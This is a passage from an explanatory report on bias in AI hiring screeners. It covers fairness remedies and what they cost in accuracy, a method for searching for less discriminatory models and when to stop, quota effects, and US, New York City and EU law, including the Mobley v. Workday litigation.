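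The results for firms partly support Kleinberg and Raghavan. Firms hired fewer of the best applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model than when they used different ones. But they did best with the latest model from each developer, even though those models agreed more often than a random selection did. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity in this market. The researchers judged quality by their own ratings of the CVs, so this result also depends on how good those ratings were.

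The applicants who benefit are mainly those the shared model ranks highly. If the model gives older applicants lower scores, fewer of them will have several offers to choose from, and those just below the cutoff can't improve their chances by applying to more firms that use the same model.

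## What it costs to prevent it, and what the law requires

Premise 4 is that nothing in training, law or competition removes statistical discrimination. Competition is unlikely to remove it, since an employer who uses an accurate group average makes better hires than one who doesn't. Developers can remove it in several ways, but the drawbacks vary a good deal and US law forbids some of these methods.

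### The price of each remedy

The simplest remedy is to withhold group membership from the model. Pope and Sydnor's method uses group membership in training but assigns every applicant the same group value when scoring them. A developer can also constrain selection rates, for instance by requiring the model to select group B at no less than four-fifths of group A's rate. Or the developer can train many models and pick the least discriminatory of the equally accurate ones.

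The earlier example of groups A and B, with mean productivities of 60 and 50, illustrates how much productivity the employer loses under the first three remedies. The groups are the same size, and the employer uses one test to hire a fifth of all applicants. Hiring at random would give an average productivity of 55.

| Hiring rule | Group B's share of hires (reliability 0.5) | Average productivity of hires (reliability 0.5) | Average productivity of hires (reliability 0.8) |
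|---|---|---|---|
| Use group averages | 10% | 67.1 | 69.4 |
| One pass mark for everyone | 26% | 66.7 | 69.3 |
| Select group B at four-fifths of group A's rate | 44% | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Select both groups at the same rate | 50% | 64.9 | 67.5 |

An employer who stops using group averages and applies a single pass mark to everyone loses less than half a point with the weaker test and almost nothing with the better one. Requiring equal selection rates loses the employer 2.2 points with the weaker test and still loses 1.8 with the better one, because the groups in this example really differ and a better test only measures that difference more precisely.

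A group-blind model produces the second row only if its other features don't reveal the group. If they reveal it completely, the model produces the first row. Pope and Sydnor's method produces the second row in both cases, as long as the features that reveal the group have no effect of their own on productivity.

These estimates also assume that the employer's records are accurate. Suppose instead that both groups have a true mean of 60, but the test and the managers' ratings both score group B 10 points too low. With the weaker test, equal selection rates would then raise the average productivity of hires from 68.1 to 69.9, although the employer's records would still show a 2.2-point drop.

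Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make this argument about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its data record who was rearrested, which depends partly on whom the police choose to arrest. A constraint that makes the model worse at predicting rearrest may therefore make it better at predicting crime. They report equivalent results for mortgages. But they note that reliable data exist only on arrests, not on who commits crimes, which makes the improvement hard to verify. Some employers can verify it more easily, by checking managers' ratings against sales or output.

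### Why many models tie

No firm finds the single most accurate set of predictions exactly, because its records are limited. Training also involves random choices, such as which records to learn from and in what order, so repeating it produces a slightly different model each time.

Two models can be equally accurate but treat groups differently, because accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of whom they affect. Suppose that groups A and B each have 50 applicants, of whom 25 are qualified, and that two models each make ten mistakes, so both are 90% accurate. The first wrongly rejects ten qualified people from group B, so it selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The second wrongly rejects three people and wrongly accepts two in each group, so it selects 48% of both.

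Small changes in predictions can also have large effects near a cutoff. With the test of reliability 0.5, raising every prediction for group B by 2 points increases the average squared error by only 4%, but it raises the share of group B with a predicted productivity above 60 from 8% to 13%.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much models vary, using three public datasets (on incomes, employment and mortgages) and three common types of model. For each combination they drew 45 samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The difference in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. They evaluated every model on the whole dataset, so the variation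 isn't just noise from small test samples.

In most cases, a developer could have reduced the gap considerably with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where choosing the smallest gap would have reduced accuracy by about 5%. However, none of the datasets includes hiring decisions or job performance, and 3,000 records is few by industry standards. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less. With enough records, retraining would produce nearly the same model every time. If the labels are sound, reducing any gap that remained would then mean giving up accuracy.

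### When to stop searching

In a paper first released in December 2025, Hays and colleagues prove that a firm running such a search can show when further retraining is no longer worthwhile. Their proof addresses sceptics' objection that the search could go on forever because the next model might always be better.

The firm first sets a threshold, which is the cost of training one more model divided by the value it places on reducing the gap by one point. It then trains models one at a time and keeps track of the smallest gap so far. The expected gain from another model is the chance that it beats the current best, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The firm knows neither number, but the improvement can't exceed the current gap. After *t* models (where *t* is at least 2), the chance of an improvement is at most

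1 − ((*t* − 1) ÷ *δ* + 1)^(−1 ÷ (*t* − 1))

where *δ* is the risk, chosen in advance, that this limit is ever wrong.

Suppose the firm accepts a 5% risk, and the best of its first 100 models has a gap of 5 percentage points. The formula limits the chance of an improvement to 7.4%, so another model would reduce the gap by at most 0.074 × 5 = 0.37 points on average. If the firm's threshold is 0.1 points and no later model has a smaller gap, it can stop after about 450 models. The 7.4% limit is cautious because the guarantee has to hold whenever the firm stops, including after an unlucky run. On average, the 101st model has only about a 1% chance of being the best so far.

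In the experiments, the true gain from another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. The procedure typically trained tens more models than necessary, and even more on the mortgage data. This hardly matters if training is cheap. Hays and colleagues put their cost at about $0.00004 per model, so 450 models would cost less than two cents.

The guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a different set of features or a better label might still produce a fairer model. Gaps measured on a limited test sample also include chance error, which usually makes the best-looking model seem better than it is. The proof assumes that this error doesn't shrink as the search continues.

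### How a quota can preserve low investment

A constraint on selection rates works like a quota, so it also affects whether people train. Coate and Loury warned that a quota can leave a group with little reason to invest in becoming qualified. They illustrate this with a test that has three possible results. In their example, 60% of group A invested and employers hired 68% of the group, while 10% of group B invested and employers hired 3% of the group.

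Suppose the law now requires employers to hire 68% of group B as well. Only 28% of the group passes or gets an unclear result, so employers must also hire more than half of those who fail. An unqualified member of group B has a good chance of getting the job anyway, which reduces the benefit of training. The share of group B that invests in training rises at first, but settles at 20%. Only 29% of group B's hires are then qualified, compared with 88% of group A's, so employers still have reason to think badly of group B. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium.

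A smaller quota works better in this example. If employers must hire 28% of group B, they can fill the quota with everyone who passes or gets an unclear result, without hiring anyone who fails. Members of group B then have the same incentive to train as members of group A, so 60% of them train. Employers then want to hire 68% of group B, so the quota is no longer needed.

The two cases differ in whether employers can meet the quota without hiring people who fail the test. Raising the target gradually, as more of the group becomes qualified, is therefore less risky than demanding equal rates at once. If group B made up more than about 40% of applicants, employers would lose so much by hiring its unqualified members that they would rather meet an equal-rates rule by hiring fewer people from group A.

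### What US law says about an accurate average

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court applied it to an accurate generalisation in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made female employees pay almost 15% more into its pension fund than men, because women live longer on average and so draw pensions for longer. Nobody disputed the average, but the Court ruled against the department because the law protects individuals, and many women don't live as long as the average man.

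An employer breaks the law if it gives its screening model applicants' sex or race and lets the model mark people down for it, however accurate the model is. The only exception is a narrow one for jobs that genuinely require a particular sex, religion or national origin.

A neutral model with unequal results falls under a second doctrine, disparate impact. The doctrine began with *Griggs*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice selects a group at a substantially lower rate. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's purpose but that the employer refuses to adopt.

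The employer's defence fits statistical discrimination by proxy uncomfortably well, because proxies can improve a model's predictions of performance and so make the model easier to present as job-related. Much then depends on the last step, and on how much accuracy or money an employer must give up for an alternative. The law is vague on this. Hays and colleagues read the cases to mean that firms need not bear significant costs but cannot dismiss an alternative just because it costs something.

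The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't legally get the results in the last two rows of the table by setting a lower pass mark for group B. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court went further and ruled against a city that threw out the results of a promotion test because they differed by race. It is legally safer to search for a better model before using one on any applicants. It is less clear whether courts would accept a model that uses race in training but not in prediction.

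### Disparate impact since 2025

In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order's stated policy is to eliminate that liability as far as possible. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

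An executive order can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. But a private plaintiff has to find out that a screener treated a whole group worse, which is hard when each applicant sees only their own result.

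The order does not change the rule in *Manhart*. Federal policy therefore still opposes a model that uses race openly, but does little about one that gets a similar result through proxies. The policy also gives employers a reason to avoid constraints on selection rates, because these could count as unequal treatment.

### Easier to detect, with access

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove. A recruiter can always give a plausible reason for a rejection, and may not know the real one. An investigator examining a trained model can check which outcome the developer chose to predict, which inputs it allowed and whose records it used. The investigator can also change an applicant's details and run the model again, or measure how much accuracy the firm would lose by using a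 different model.

They said this depends on rules that require firms to keep their data and models and open them to inspection. Without such rules, outsiders can inspect them only if the firm agrees, as pymetrics did for the researchers who studied it, or through a lawsuit.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how slow the second route is. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications. Mobley is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He reported more than 100 rejections from employers that used the software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which could make a vendor directly liable. In June 2026, claims under California law also survived, because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias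 Suit* reported.

The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings Workday made on 10 November 2026. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which it says could include millions of people. In the other, it asks the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim since the court provisionally approved it in May 2025.

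Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those 15,000 people. Among the employers the applicants describe, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. Applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups, but most applications end that way however employers screen them, so the features could still have changed many people's chances.

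Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data obtained from the company don't include it. After nearly four years, the plaintiffs in the leading case on age discrimination by screeners apparently still can't make the basic comparison between age groups. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

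New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that they use the tool. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and race, but not by age or disability, and the law sets no passing standard. The audit doesn't measure job performance, so it can't identify statistical discrimination.

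Compliance appears to have been poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but they deter few employers if the city doesn't look for violations. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's review of 32 companies had found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

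### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates hiring software before anyone complains. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, document how the system works and make sure it can keep logs. According to *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's note on the Commission's draft guidelines, an employer can't avoid the high-risk label just by having a person review the output.

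These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, amended the Act to delay them for hiring. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new date for high-risk systems in employment as 2 December 2027. Most of the Act's other rules began to apply in August 2026, and a ban on software that reads emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025.

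The EU delayed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards setting out how developers can comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The new date, December 2027, is fixed, but screeners already on the market by then don't have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly, so a vendor could keep selling an old one. It is less clear how this applies to a model that an employer regularly retrains on its own hires.

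Until then, applicants in Europe rely on older equality laws, which prohibit both direct discrimination and neutral practices that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage. But testing a screener under those laws requires data on applicants' groups, and data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity and disability. The amended Act eases this restriction by letting developers and employers use such data to detect and correct bias, though it doesn't require employers to do so. They may use the data only if no other data would do, and must delete them afterwards.
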